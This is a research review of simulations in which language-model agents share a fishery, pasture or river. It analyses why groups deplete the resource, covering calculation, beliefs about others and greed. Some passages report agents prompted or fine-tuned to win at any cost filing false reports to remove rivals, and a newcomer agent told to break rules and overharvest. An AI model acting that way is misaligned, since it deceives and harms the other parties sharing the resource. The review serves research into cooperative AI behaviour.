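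Four reckless agents would therefore have almost the whole run to notice the decline and stop, while twenty would have only one round. An agent that always took 30 fish would be well within its share in a group of four but far over it in a group of twenty. None of these agents needs a minimum catch, though, so larger groups have less for each agent but don't face the strict scarcity in which someone must starve.

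Ye and Steinhardt designed the experiment to study rule enforcement. To make half of the agents behave badly, they either fine-tuned those agents on unrelated harmful data, such as bad medical advice, or prompted them to win at any cost. Agents could report each other for breaking fishing norms, and in the simplest version any report removed its target. With the aggressive prompts, the fishery runs broke down within three rounds because false reports had removed most of the agents, so the short runs are not evidence of overfishing.

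The researchers found no clear trend in false reports as the group grew from 4 to 20. They suggest that false reporting may benefit an agent at any level of competition, or that the models may not adjust their strategy to it. Another possible explanation is that removing a rival gains an agent less in a larger group. If the regrowth is split equally, removing one rival raises each remaining agent's share by a third in a group of four, but by only about 5% in a group of twenty. The incentive to file a false report therefore need not increase as each agent's share shrinks.

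Whether more users cause scarcity also depends on how the simulation defines a harvest. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent takes a share of the stock rather than a number of units it chooses. With n agents and a stock S, a cooperator takes S/(2n) and a defector takes S/n. A group made up only of cooperators therefore removes half of the stock regardless of how many agents it has, and if the resource was full before the harvest, it grows back completely.

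The outcome of that game depends on the proportion of cooperators, f. The harvest leaves fS/2, and a small remaining stock triples. The resource can therefore recover from a low level only if 3f/2 is greater than 1, which means that more than two-thirds of the agents have to cooperate, whatever the group size. Comparing large and small groups under this rule could show whether size changes the agents' willingness to cooperate, but not how they cope when there are too many of them for the resource.

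The clearest sign that group size itself matters comes from the fishery simulation that tests elected leaders, where leaderless GPT-4.1 groups of twenty collapsed much sooner than groups of eight. Agents in the larger groups may not have reduced their catch enough to match their smaller shares, or they may have expected less restraint from nineteen others than from seven.

### Starting with less

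No published study with language-model agents appears to have varied only the initial stock. Most simulations begin with a full resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, for example, four agents with equal power start with a full pool of $120 and keep it close to that level.

Groups that overfish in the first round face a low stock in the second, but they are a poor substitute for the missing experiment because the researchers haven't assigned the low stock at random. These groups' agents have already overfished and know who took what, whereas a group that inherits a depleted lake has no record of broken promises and no one to blame for the low stock.

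The experiment would be easy to run in GovSim, and unlike a lower growth rate, it would test whether agents recognize when the sustainable catch is not the best one. In the earlier example of a lake with 20 tons, letting the stock recover first yielded far more fish than harvesting at the threshold. If agents need fish every month, as in the self-governance study, they may not be able to wait, so a low starting stock would threaten their survival as well as test their planning.

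### How people respond to scarcity

Experiments with people also find that scarcity makes a commons harder to sustain. Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015), in *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, asked forest users in Ethiopia to play a game about cutting trees in a communal forest. Those who faced scarcity cooperated less than those with a more abundant forest. The effect could also depend on the users' history. Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues (2015), in *Framed field experiment on resource scarcity & extraction*, studied Colombian farmers who took water in turn, and described the farmers' generosity as path-dependent.

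Slow regrowth poses a similar problem in the laboratory. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* starts from a model in which a fast-growing resource survives even if its users are selfish, while a slow-growing one runs out. In the experiment, groups managed the resource well only if it regrew quickly and enough members had shown before the game that they would follow a rule even when it left them worse off. Among the language-model groups without laws, nearly half lost at least one agent even on the lake that could feed everyone.

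People are not a high standard for the models. *Behavioral patterns behind the demise of the commons* reports on 31 groups of Chinese and Spanish participants who harvested a virtual forest for profit. Only two groups settled at the maximum sustainable yield. All the others took too much, and about half of the groups passed the point of no recovery or were heading toward it.

In *Management of common pool resources in a nation-wide experiment*, Tisserand, Hopfensitz and colleagues ran a one-shot extraction game with 2,813 people in eleven French cities, using small and large groups and low and high recovery rates. Participants used the resource more sustainably when they were told a sustainable amount to take. The universalization hint in GovSim also gives agents a number, so part of its benefit could come from sparing them the calculation.

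## Do groups collapse because agents cannot work out the sustainable yield?

Poor calculation explains some collapses but not all. Weak models often can't work out the sustainable yield, and without help their groups almost never survive. But some models that calculated it almost perfectly still used up the resource in the first month.

### The claim

Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models fail because they can't "formulate and analyze hypotheses" about the long-term effects of their actions on the group. Their abstract presents this as a finding, while the body of the paper says only that it "may" be the reason. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* repeats the claim without the "may". Later commentary on GovSim concludes that if collapse is a failure of reasoning rather than alignment (whether a model's goals are the ones its developers intended), it should become rarer as models get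 better at reasoning.

An agent may fail to work out the sustainable yield in two ways. It may be unable to calculate the yield even when asked directly, or it may be able to but not think to do so before choosing its catch. An arithmetic test can detect only the first failure.

### Three skill tests

Piatti and colleagues gave the models short tests outside the simulation. Each test had 150 problems, made by putting different numbers into a template. Every problem starts with the rules of the simulation and the current stock. The table shows a slightly reworded question from each of three tests, for a lake that holds 80 tons. A fourth test depends on what the agent believes about the other agents, so it bears on a different explanation for collapse.

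| Test | Sample question | Correct answer | R² with survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | If each fisherman catches 10 tons, how many tons will there be next month? | 60 | 0.69 |
| Sustainable choice | How many tons would you catch this month? | 0 to 8 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | If all five catch the same amount, what is the most each can take so that at least 80 tons remain after the fish double? | 8 | 0.76 |

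R² is the share of the variation in survival time between models that a linear regression on their test scores accounts for. All three relationships are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

In the sustainable-choice test, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios. GPT-4o had the highest average, choosing sustainably on 53% of the fishery questions, 27% of the pasture questions and 9% of the pollution questions.

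The range of correct answers in the table assumes that Piatti and colleagues compared each choice with one agent's share. "Threshold" could also mean the group limit, and the word is equally ambiguous in their over-usage measure. Claude-3 Haiku's score of 0% in the fishery supports the assumption, because under the group limit every one of its answers would have had to exceed half the lake. In the simulation, its agents' catches were almost equal, which suggests that they each requested about 20 tons from a full lake.

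### What the correlations can't show

A correlation across models doesn't show that poor calculation causes collapse. The models that calculate well tend to be larger and more thoroughly trained. They are also likely to be better at following instructions and predicting what others will do, and their developers may have trained them more heavily to be considerate. Any of these differences could be what prevents collapse. To isolate the effect of calculation, an experiment would have to change only that in a single model, for example by giving the agents a calculator that returns the threshold.

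The correlations also depend on a few models. Eleven of the sixteen lasted less than two months on average, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between those eleven and the other five.

The highest correlation, 0.92 for sustainable choice, is the least informative because the test uses the same prompt that agents get at their first harvest in the simulation. A model that answers "20" for a full lake in the test will probably take 20 tons in month one. The correlation therefore mainly shows that models behave consistently when they get the same question twice. It doesn't show whether the answer came from bad arithmetic, distrust, greed or something else.

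The threshold test is a better measure of ability because it states the goal and has one right answer. Its results by scenario suggest that being able to calculate the threshold helps but isn't enough. No combination of model and scenario with a published score below 59% had a run that reached month 12, but at least seven combinations that scored 59% or higher also had no run that lasted that long.

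Llama-3-70B is the clearest example of a model that could work out the sustainable threshold but still overused the resource. It got the threshold right on 100% of the fishery questions and 97% in each of the other scenarios. When asked how much it would take, it chose a sustainable amount at most 4% of the time, and its groups used up the resource in the first month of every run. Claude-3 Opus answered every threshold question correctly in the pollution scenario, but all five of its runs there also ended after one month.

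Neither model can have failed because the calculation was too hard. However, the threshold question specifies what to calculate, and the harvest prompt doesn't. These results are therefore still compatible with Piatti and colleagues' claim if the models failed because they don't attempt the calculation unless prompted.

The dynamics scores are harder to interpret. Llama-3-70B predicted next month's fish stock correctly only 16% of the time, although finding the threshold requires the same doubling calculation. The low score may reflect how the model read the question or how the program marked the answer. In the pollution scenario, the question seems to be at fault, because models are asked how polluted the river will be, but the published formula for the correct answer gives the percentage of unpolluted water. A model that correctly answered "20% polluted" would be marked wrong because the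 formula gives 80. This could explain why Claude-3 Opus scored 11% on dynamics and 100% on the threshold.

### Newer models can do the arithmetic

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gave similar tests of 50 questions each to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Its shared pool of money doubles after each round, up to the starting level of $120.

All six models computed the next round's pool almost perfectly. When choosing between taking the maximum now and a sustainable strategy that yields more over several rounds, they chose correctly 92% to 96% of the time. At least in this setting, they could analyze the long-term effects that Piatti and colleagues thought most models couldn't.

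In another test, models had to give a harvest within one agent's sustainable share. In games between equals, models that scored higher tended to survive longer (R² = 0.55), but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). It also depends on one model, o4-mini, which scored 82% and survived two runs in five, because the other five models survived all twelve rounds in every run. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports that accuracy on the tests had little to do with survival in games where one agent could seize the whole pool.

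GPT-4o-mini is the most useful case because researchers have also tested it in GovSim. It scored 100% on choosing a sustainable harvest from the money pool, but its agents took twice the safe amount in GovSim's fishery. The two games reward restraint differently. In the money game, an agent earns a third of every dollar it takes plus a quarter of every dollar left in the pool, so each extra dollar it takes gains it only about 8 cents in that round, and it can't take more than $30. In GovSim, an agent keeps the full value of its catch and earns nothing from the fish it leaves until a later harvest. GPT-4o-mini's groups survived every money game between equals, so an inability to halve the stock and divide by the number of agents probably doesn't explain its failure in the fishery.

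These tests don't include the largest models of 2026. But the calculation is unlikely to be an obstacle for them, since GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, could do it.

### The universalization hint

The universalization experiment comes closer to testing cause, because it compares the same models with and without one extra line in the agent's memory. Piatti and colleagues took the idea from moral philosophy and psychology, and expected it to make the long-term consequences more obvious. In the fishery, the line is "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". The program replaces F with a number based on the current stock, which in practice is 10 when the lake is full.

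The experiment covered fourteen models in the three scenarios. The hint increased survival time by an average of 4 months and each agent's total gain by an average of 29 units (p < 0.001 for both), excluding two model-scenario combinations that already lasted the full 12 months. The average gain in survival time, calculated from the published tables, was 6.0 months in the fishery, 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 in the pollution scenario.

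The average also combines very different results across models. Ten of the 40 combinations rose to a survival rate of 100%, while 21 still had no run that reached month 12. The table compares three models' survival rates with their scores on the threshold test.

| Model | Scenario | Threshold score | Survival without hint | Survival with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Fishery | 100% | 0% | 100% |
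| Llama-3-70B | Pasture | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Pollution | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude-3 Haiku | Fishery | 9% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude-3 Haiku | Pasture | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Claude-3 Haiku | Pollution | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-110B | Fishery | 94% | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen-110B | Pasture | 13% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-110B | Pollution | 59% | 20% | 100% |

If agents overharvest only because they can't calculate the threshold, the hint should help models that fail the threshold test and do little for those that pass it. Haiku in the fishery and Qwen-110B in the pasture fit this prediction. Llama-3-70B doesn't, because it could already calculate the threshold, and its groups still went from always collapsing to always surviving in two scenarios when given the hint.

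In the pasture, the same model's groups still used up all the grass in the first month, but their equality score fell from 92% to 67%. This may be because some agents followed the hint and others took the grass they left.

Curvo and colleagues repeated the experiment in the fishery and again found a large effect. With the hint, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini went from collapse within two months to surviving every run. The GPT-4o-mini agents each went from taking 20 tons in a single month to taking exactly 10 tons a month all year. The two Llama-2 models they tested still emptied the lake in the first month.

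### A number or a moral idea?

The hint gives the agent the safe amount and also suggests a moral way of thinking, by asking the agent to imagine that everyone acts alike. Either could cause an improvement, so the experiment can't show that the agents hadn't known the safe amount.

GPT-4o's results suggest that knowing the sustainable yield matters, at least for that model. Without the hint, its agents were too cautious and caught an average of 71 tons each in the fishery. With it, they caught 117. Curvo and colleagues found nearly the same increase, from 71 to 116. Learning that 10 tons is safe would lead cautious agents to catch more fish, but a purely moral appeal to consider the group probably wouldn't.

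To separate the two effects, researchers could run four versions of the prompt with the same model.

| | No number | With the number |
|---|---|---|
| **No appeal to what everyone does** | The standard prompt | "10 tons is one fifth of what the lake can replace this month." |
| **With the appeal** | "Before you decide, ask what would happen if everyone did the same." | The universalization hint |

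If groups collapse mainly because agents don't know the sustainable yield, a hint that only states the yield should work almost as well as the full hint. The appeal alone should then do little for a model such as Haiku, which can't calculate the yield. If the appeal alone prevents collapse in groups of Llama-3-70B agents, those agents could already calculate the yield but needed a reason to do so or to act on the result.

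A fifth version could state a number that is too low, such as 5 tons. Agents that copy the figure would take 5, while agents that check it would notice that 10 is still safe. The comparison would also need more than five runs per version, since even a difference between one surviving run and four could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

### Better results without a number

Yuan and colleagues haven't run that comparison, but their experiment shows that agents can improve a great deal without being told the sustainable catch. Besides the plain prompt described earlier, they tested one they call Theory of Scene. Before choosing an action, the agent must write down whether the agents' work overlaps and whether they need to act together, take turns or divide something up. Yuan and colleagues used the same text for a cooking game and a target-picking game, so it can't contain GovSim's sustainable catch.

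With this prompt, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B groups lasted an average of 10.2 months across the three scenarios, compared with 3.2 under the plain prompt. The model and the rules were the same, and the agents couldn't talk in either case. The model must therefore have been able to find a sustainable amount, or something close to it, once prompted to consider how the agents should share the resource. Letting models reason for longer had a similar effect on one of the three models in the energy-reserve experiment.

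Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt. Without the question about overlapping work, survival fell to 7.0 months. They explain that the agents then divided up the full capacity of the resource, which is more than it can sustain. For a full lake, that means 20 tons each instead of 10.

This mistake could explain why so many groups in GovSim empty the lake with identical catches of 20 tons. An agent that divides 100 tons by 5 gets the arithmetic right and takes an equal share, but it is dividing all the fish in the lake instead of only the fish that the lake can replace. Short-sighted agents that wanted the money now would also split everything equally, so the catches alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

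The prompt asks each agent to work out a division for the whole team, which encourages it to see the others as partners. As with the universalization hint, some of the improvement could therefore come from a more cooperative attitude rather than better reasoning.

### Are two variables harder than one?

Piatti and colleagues attribute the better results in the fishery to its having only one variable, fish, while the other scenarios have two. Since the arithmetic is identical in all of them, the difference must come from how agents translate the story into arithmetic or from how the story frames the choice.

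The skill tests give mixed support to the translation account. Averaged over fifteen models, threshold scores were about 47% in the fishery, 33% in the pasture and 36% in the pollution scenario. Qwen-110B dropped from 94% in the fishery to 13% in the pasture, so it seems to have had trouble with the change of story. But on the dynamics test, the models did better in the pasture than in the fishery, averaging 64% against 52%. If converting flocks into grass were the main difficulty, it should have lowered those scores too.

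The questions also differ in wording. The fishery version of the threshold question includes a reminder that the population will double, while the pasture version only asks how many flocks the shepherds can take without shrinking the grass. The pasture rules also switch between "sheep" and "flocks of sheep". The pollution rules give damage per pallet of widgets, but some questions are about single widgets. Some of the lower scores could come from unclear wording rather than the number of variables.

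Translation can't explain every collapse outside the fishery. Claude-3 Opus never got the threshold wrong in the pasture or pollution tests, but its groups survived four of five pasture runs and none of the pollution runs. Both scenarios have two variables, so some other difference between them must have affected what its agents did. The rubbish scenario that Curvo and colleagues added also suggests that the scenario itself affects behavior, since several models that emptied the lake kept the house clean under the same mathematical structure.

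Framing could matter because a model has learned different things about fishing, grazing and manufacturing. Overfishing is a familiar cautionary tale, and a prompt about a lake may evoke it. A prompt about a factory owner deciding how many widgets to make may seem more like an ordinary business problem, where producing more is usually better. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

A modified fishery could test whether groups do worse in the other two stories because agents must convert one quantity into another or because the stories are framed differently. Each fisherman would decide how many boats to send out, and each boat would catch one ton of fish. The agents would then have to convert boats into fish, but the story would still be about overfishing. If groups did as badly with boats as they do with sheep, the conversion would be the likely cause. If they did as well as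 in the standard fishery, framing would be the better explanation.

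## Do groups collapse because agents misjudge what the others will take?

Misjudging what the others will take could explain many collapses, including collapses among models that can calculate the sustainable yield. The evidence is indirect, because no published GovSim experiment appears to have asked agents how much they expected the others to take and compared their answers with what the others took. Researchers have instead stopped the agents from talking, prompted them to predict one another, and told them whom to trust.

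### From the group's limit to one agent's catch

A full lake can supply 50 tons a month, but each agent chooses only its own catch. It can safely take only what the other four leave of those 50 tons.

| Expected catch of each of the other four | Safe catch for the fifth agent |
|---|---|
| 5 tons | 30 tons |
| 8 tons | 18 tons |
| 10 tons | 10 tons |
| 12 tons | 2 tons |
| 20 tons | None, because the lake will shrink anyway |

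An agent that underestimates the catch of each of the four others by one ton will overestimate its own safe catch by four tons. A one-ton error in the group's limit changes that estimate by only one ton.

Suppose four agents each take 10 tons, but Luke expects them to take 20 each. He thinks they will remove 80 tons in total and that he can't keep the lake's fish stock from shrinking. If he cares about income, he takes the 20 tons he expects to remain, because he can expect to get back only 0.4 tons for each ton he leaves. If he cares more about the fish, he takes nothing, so that those 20 tons can grow to 40.

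In fact, the others remove only 40 tons. If Luke takes 20, next month's stock falls to 80 tons. If he takes nothing, he gives up 10 tons for no benefit, since the lake would have refilled even if he had taken them.

Too much optimism can do more damage. If Luke expects the others to take 5 tons each, he can take 30 and believe the total will be exactly 50. If they actually take 10 each, the total is 70, and the remaining 30 tons grow to only 60. Luke has overfished even though he knew the yield and wanted to protect the lake.

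If all five agents care about income and expect the others to take 20 tons each, they each take 20, which empties the lake and makes every forecast correct. This is a version of the equilibrium in which everyone grabs because everyone else does. The catches would be the same if each agent divided all the fish by five without thinking about the others.

### A belief test that asks for no forecast

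The fourth skill test by Piatti and colleagues is supposed to measure whether a model can form beliefs about the other agents. The model must work out the most that each fisherman can catch from a lake with 80 tons of fish if at least 80 tons are to remain after the fish double. The threshold test described earlier has the same question and the same correct answer, 8 tons, but it also includes the assumption that all five fishermen catch the same amount.

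Scores on the belief test account for more of the variation in survival time between models (R² = 0.82) than scores on the version that assumes equal harvests (R² = 0.76). Piatti and colleagues observe that models able to form beliefs about others survive longer than models that need the equal-harvest assumption.

However, the test does not require a prediction of what the others will do. A model can reach the expected answer by assuming that everyone catches the same amount, as the phrase "each fisherman" suggests. If a model predicts that the others will take 20 tons each and concludes that no catch is safe, its answer is marked wrong, even if the prediction is accurate. Llama-3-70B gave the expected answer to 76% of the fishery questions. Agents in its own groups took an average of 20 tons each from a full lake, so a forecast of 10 tons each would have been too low.

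The difference between 0.82 and 0.76 could also easily be due to chance (p is about 0.35). There are few models, each contributes one data point, and their scores on the two tests are highly correlated (0.96 across the fifteen models with results in all three scenarios).

A single language model can change the results by more than that. Regressions recalculated from the published tables give an R² of only about 0.61 for the belief test and 0.49 for the equal-harvest test. Leaving out Llama-3-70B, which did well on both tests but whose groups always collapsed in the first month, raises the R² values to about 0.84 and 0.76.

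The tests do show that some models rely on being told to assume equal harvests. GPT-3.5's score in the fishery fell from 61% with the assumption to 1% without it, while GPT-4o's rose from 97% to 100%. But GPT-3.5 may have misread the question rather than formed a different belief about the other fishermen. For example, it may have given the group's limit instead of one agent's share.

### Groups that cannot talk

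If agents misjudge one another, letting them talk should help. In the comparison of four models described earlier, Piatti and colleagues found that over-usage was about 22 percentage points higher without discussion. However, survival time hardly changed, and the way they count decisions may have exaggerated the gap in over-usage.

The average also combines opposite results from different models. Without discussion, over-usage rose in all three scenarios for GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Claude-3 Opus, but fell in all three for Qwen-110B. Agents also shared the resource slightly less evenly without discussion, with equality about 4 points lower (p < 0.001). The average gain was 4 units lower, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.398).

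GPT-4o's silent fishery groups overfished in 32% of their decisions and still survived every run. So individual agents can take too much without the group collapsing, if others take less or the group cuts back in later months. These agents either predicted one another's catches roughly correctly or adjusted in time when they were wrong.

Some of the differences can't come from the conversation. In the pollution scenario, Claude-3 Opus groups that could talk collapsed before they had said anything, while silent groups of the same model lasted longer. Something else, such as the wording of the rules or chance, must have affected the first harvest.

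The comparison also leaves out the models whose groups nearly always collapsed. Most of those groups emptied the lake in month one, before the first discussion could correct any expectations.

### What the agents talk about

Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to sort the agents' messages into eight types, which they combined into three groups. "Information" covers stating facts, pointing out problems and proposing solutions. "Negotiation" covers persuading, seeking consensus and disagreeing. "Relational" covers making excuses and imposing punishments.

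The paper's introduction says 62% of messages are negotiation, but its results section says 54%, with 45% information and 1% relational. The twelve values in the detailed tables, which cover four models in three scenarios, average 62%, and it is unclear where the 54% comes from. Both figures are rough, because one of the researchers labeled 100 messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4-turbo on only 72% of them.

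Negotiation's share of messages varied widely between models. It was about 80% for GPT-4o in every scenario, but for Qwen-110B it was 66% in the fishery, 20% in the pasture and 30% in the pollution scenario. Qwen-110B was the only model whose over-usage was no lower with discussion. However, its fishery groups negotiated as much as those of Claude-3 Opus and still overfished no less than its silent groups, so its results are weak evidence that bargaining helps more than exchanging facts.

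In most conversations, the agents settled on limits at or below the sustainable threshold. GPT-4-turbo agents often argued for taking less than they safely could. An agent that had caught much more than the others usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share. Punishment was very rare, so these groups don't seem to have relied on the threats that sustain cooperation in economic models.

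### What a conversation could change

A message like "let's each take 10 tons" could help in several ways. An agent that couldn't calculate the yield now has the number. One that expected the others to take 20 may now expect 10. One that was tempted to take more may feel bound by the agreement. Piatti and colleagues' categories can't separate these effects, because the message both proposes a solution and seeks consensus.

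In the pasture, Claude-3 Opus could already calculate the threshold, but its groups lasted much longer with discussion. Discussion therefore probably didn't help mainly by supplying the number. It may have reminded the agents to do the calculation, changed what they expected from each other, or made them feel committed.

In Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, the GPT-4o-mini agent that agreed to cut its catch did so only if everyone else did the same, which hints that expectations about others matter. If the agent had only needed to know how much to catch, it would have had less reason to add that condition. Still, models are trained on many negotiations in which people make conditional offers, so the wording may reflect that training more than a belief about the others.

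Agents also have reason to doubt what they hear. An agent that plans to overfish benefits if the others hold back, so it has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest agent does. A promise alone should therefore do little to reassure a suspicious listener. It becomes more informative once the mayor has read out the catches, because the others can then check whether the speaker kept its word.

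When catches are public, agents can correct their expectations of one another even if nobody speaks. The households in the energy-reserve experiment lacked this information. In GovSim, asking each agent to forecast the others' catches just before and just after the discussion would show directly whether the discussion changed its expectations.

### Predicting the others without talking

Yuan and colleagues come closest to manipulating how agents think about one another. In their silent games, all five agents run on the same model and differ only in their labels, A0 to A4. The researchers changed the reasoning each agent had to write out before choosing its harvest, and compared their Theory of Scene prompt with six alternatives.

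Three of the alternatives make the agent consider the other agents' behavior. The classic "theory of mind" prompt has it predict their next actions, check its earlier predictions against what they did, and choose its best response. ProAgent has it infer the intentions behind their actions, and HypMinds has it test hypotheses about their strategies. The table gives average survival time in months.

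| Prompt | Considers the others' behavior? | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning (ReAct) | No | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Choose the option that stands out (Focal) | No | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Reject arbitrary conventions (CFD) | No | 10.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Classic theory of mind | Yes | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| ProAgent | Yes | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
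| HypMinds | Yes | 9.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Theory of Scene | No | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 10.2 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor results of the prediction prompts to a race for the resource. An agent that predicts that the others will harvest heavily has a reason to take the resource before they do, and all five agents reason the same way. Harvests within a month are simultaneous, so an agent can't get ahead of the others that month, but it can take fish they would otherwise catch later.

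This explanation fits ProAgent, whose groups did worse than those with the plain prompt, but not HypMinds, whose groups lasted much longer, or classic theory of mind, whose groups lasted slightly longer. Thinking about the others isn't harmful in itself, so the outcome must depend on what an agent predicts and how it responds.

A second comparison better isolates the effect of prediction. Yuan and colleagues added the Theory of Scene questions to the classic theory-of-mind prompt, so the agents answered them but still chose a best response to their predictions. These groups lasted an average of 4.7 months, compared with 10.2 months for groups that answered the same questions without making predictions.

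This is the best evidence so far that expectations about others contribute to collapse, but it doesn't show that the expectations were wrong. If five copies of a model all predict a heavy harvest and respond by harvesting heavily, their predictions are correct. In a separate game where two agents pick targets, Yuan and colleagues measured how often predictions made with the classic prompt matched the partner's choice. They matched more than 90% of the time when both agents needed to pick the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they needed to pick different ones. Measuring harvest predictions the same way would show whether GovSim agents misjudge one another or correctly predict a collapse they help cause.

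Agents with the Theory of Scene prompt barely needed to know what the others were doing. When the researchers hid the others' past actions, groups still lasted 9.8 months, not significantly shorter than when those actions were visible. The agents may manage without this information only because they all use the same model and prompt, and so arrive at a similar division of the catch. An agent that didn't know a greedy newcomer had joined would have no reason to change its catch.

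Groups that survived longer also didn't always harvest more. In the pasture, Theory of Scene groups lasted 8.6 months and collected 254 units in total, while the groups told to reject arbitrary conventions lasted 6.0 months and collected 257.

The universalization hint could also work by correcting an agent's beliefs about what the others will take. In a group of five copies of one model, the assumption that everyone acts alike is close to accurate, since the others receive nearly the same prompt and will probably make a similar choice. An agent that had expected the others to take 10 tons while it took 20 might correct that belief when it reads the hint, without learning any new arithmetic or becoming more considerate.

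### Telling agents whom to trust

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* changes what agents are told about one another but not the fishery itself. Each agent's prompt gives scores for its relationships. In one prompt, for example, John's attitude toward Kate is 1, the most positive value, and his attitude toward Jack is −1, the most negative. The relationships are mutual, and every agent sees all of them. The prompt instructs the agent to consider them in every decision.

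The experiment covers three kinds of relationship. Attitude is how much one agent likes another, trust is how much it believes what the other says, and influence is how readily it follows the other's proposals. The researchers ran groups of three and five agents, with five runs per condition. They scored each condition from 0 to 100, with three-quarters of the weight on survival time, survival rate and avoiding over-usage, and the rest on total gain and equality.

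The table shows how many points higher groups of three scored when all relationships were positive than when all were negative.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

Ten of the twelve differences are clearly positive. The exceptions are Qwen-3-32B's results for attitude and influence, where the 95% confidence intervals include zero.

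GPT-4.1's differences are almost as large as the scale allows. A perfect run scores 100, while three agents that split the whole lake equally in month one would score about 17, if over-usage is measured against an equal share. The gap of about 81 points is what we would expect if nearly all the positive groups managed the lake well and nearly all the negative groups emptied it immediately. Both conditions used the same model and growth rule, so an inability to calculate the yield can't explain the difference.

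It is harder to say whether beliefs explain this. Distrust should make an agent doubt the others' promises and expect them to overfish. But the prompt describes a negative attitude as hostility and resentment, which gives an agent a reason to harm the others even if it expects them to hold back. For GPT-4.1, trust and attitude had practically the same effect. The model may have treated both as a general instruction to cooperate or compete, without drawing separate conclusions about what the others would do.

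Positive relationships also generally led to better scores than negative ones in groups of five, although scores didn't always rise as more relationships became positive. An equal share of the same lake is 10 tons per agent in a group of five, compared with 16.7 in a group of three. The experiment wasn't designed to separate the effect of this smaller share from that of having more agents to predict.

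In the groups of five, the researchers also varied which pairs had a stated relationship. The relationships formed a chain, a star around one agent or a branching tree, but all the agents could still talk to one another. For Llama-3.3-70B, positive influence raised the score by 41.0 points in the chain, 27.2 in the star and only 0.3 in the tree, compared with groups that had no stated relationships. Each network has four stated relationships, so their number can't explain the difference. Some of the difference could be due to chance, since there were only five runs per condition.

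Telling agents that their relationships were positive did not reliably raise scores compared with telling them nothing about relationships. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B did better in some conditions and worse in others. Even telling agents that all their relationships were neutral changed the results. In groups of three, scores were lower than with no stated relationships in 11 of 12 comparisons, although the agents had learned nothing new about the lake or how much the others would take.

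## Do groups collapse because agents are greedy?

Greed explains few of the reported collapses. A deliberately selfish agent can make a group collapse, but when ordinary groups empty the lake, every member ends up worse off, and some surviving groups take much less than they safely could. The best evidence of self-interest comes from a different game, in which acting selfishly benefits the agent.

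### What counts as greed

An agent is greedy if it knows how much the group can safely take, expects the others to keep to their shares, and still takes more than its own share because it puts its income above theirs. A large catch alone doesn't show greed, because impatience or fear could also cause it. An impatient agent gives too little weight to later months, and a fearful one takes fish because it thinks the others will take them first. Putting the same agent in a group with different agents would distinguish these motives.

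| Motive | Alone on the lake | With four others that are certain to keep to their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Greed | Holds back | Takes more than its share |
| Impatience | Takes too much | Takes more than its share |
| Fear | Holds back | Holds back |

GovSim's rules tell each agent to earn as much as possible in the long run, so an agent that considers only income may be obeying its prompt rather than being greedy. Researchers could test this separately by removing that instruction, which should change the agent's behavior if it was only obeying. No published GovSim experiment appears to have done this.

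### Emptying the lake is poor selfishness

Following the income instruction well means leaving fish in the lake. If the agents split a full lake in the first month, each earns only as much as it would from two months of sharing. Even an agent that takes 60 tons for itself earns only as much as it would from six months of sharing.

Taking slightly too much doesn't benefit an agent either, unless the others make up for it. Suppose four agents take 10 tons every month, whatever happens, and Luke takes 11. He gains one ton, but the lake refills only to 98 tons, so he has to give up two tons the next month, catching only 8, to restore it.

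A greedy agent can gain if the others reduce their catches. If Luke takes 30 tons every month and the other four cut their catches to 5 tons each, the group stays at its limit of 50 tons, and Luke collects 360 tons in a year. Successful greed would therefore leave a healthy lake and very unequal catches, with an equality score of 60% in this example. In the fishery runs by Piatti and colleagues, the GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo groups that survived scored about 98%.

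An empty lake after one month fits greed only if the agents were also very impatient or misunderstood the game. It fits fear of the other agents better, because holding back is pointless if they take everything.

Greed also doesn't easily explain why copies of one model behave differently. Llama-3-8B's groups used up the river in the first month of every pollution run, with an average equality score of 43%. That score is consistent with two factory owners each using nearly half the clean water while the other three made about one pallet each. All five ran on the same model at temperature zero, and their first prompts differed in little besides the names. A stable preference for income should have led all five to similar choices.

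### A newcomer who doesn't care about the lake

Piatti and colleagues also tested an agent prompted to be selfish. Four GPT-4o agents share the resource for three months, and a fifth joins in month four with no knowledge of the earlier months. Its prompt says it wants only to make money, doesn't care whether the lake has fish in the future, and is willing to break the rules. The prompt mixes greed with impatience, since an agent that doesn't care about the lake's future also gives up its own later income. The table compares these groups with the standard GPT-4o runs.

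| Scenario | Survival rate | Survival time in months | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 100% → 100% | 12.0 → 12.0 | 98.0% → 85.8% |
| Pasture | 20% → 0% | 6.6 → 4.4 | 94.7% → 86.7% |
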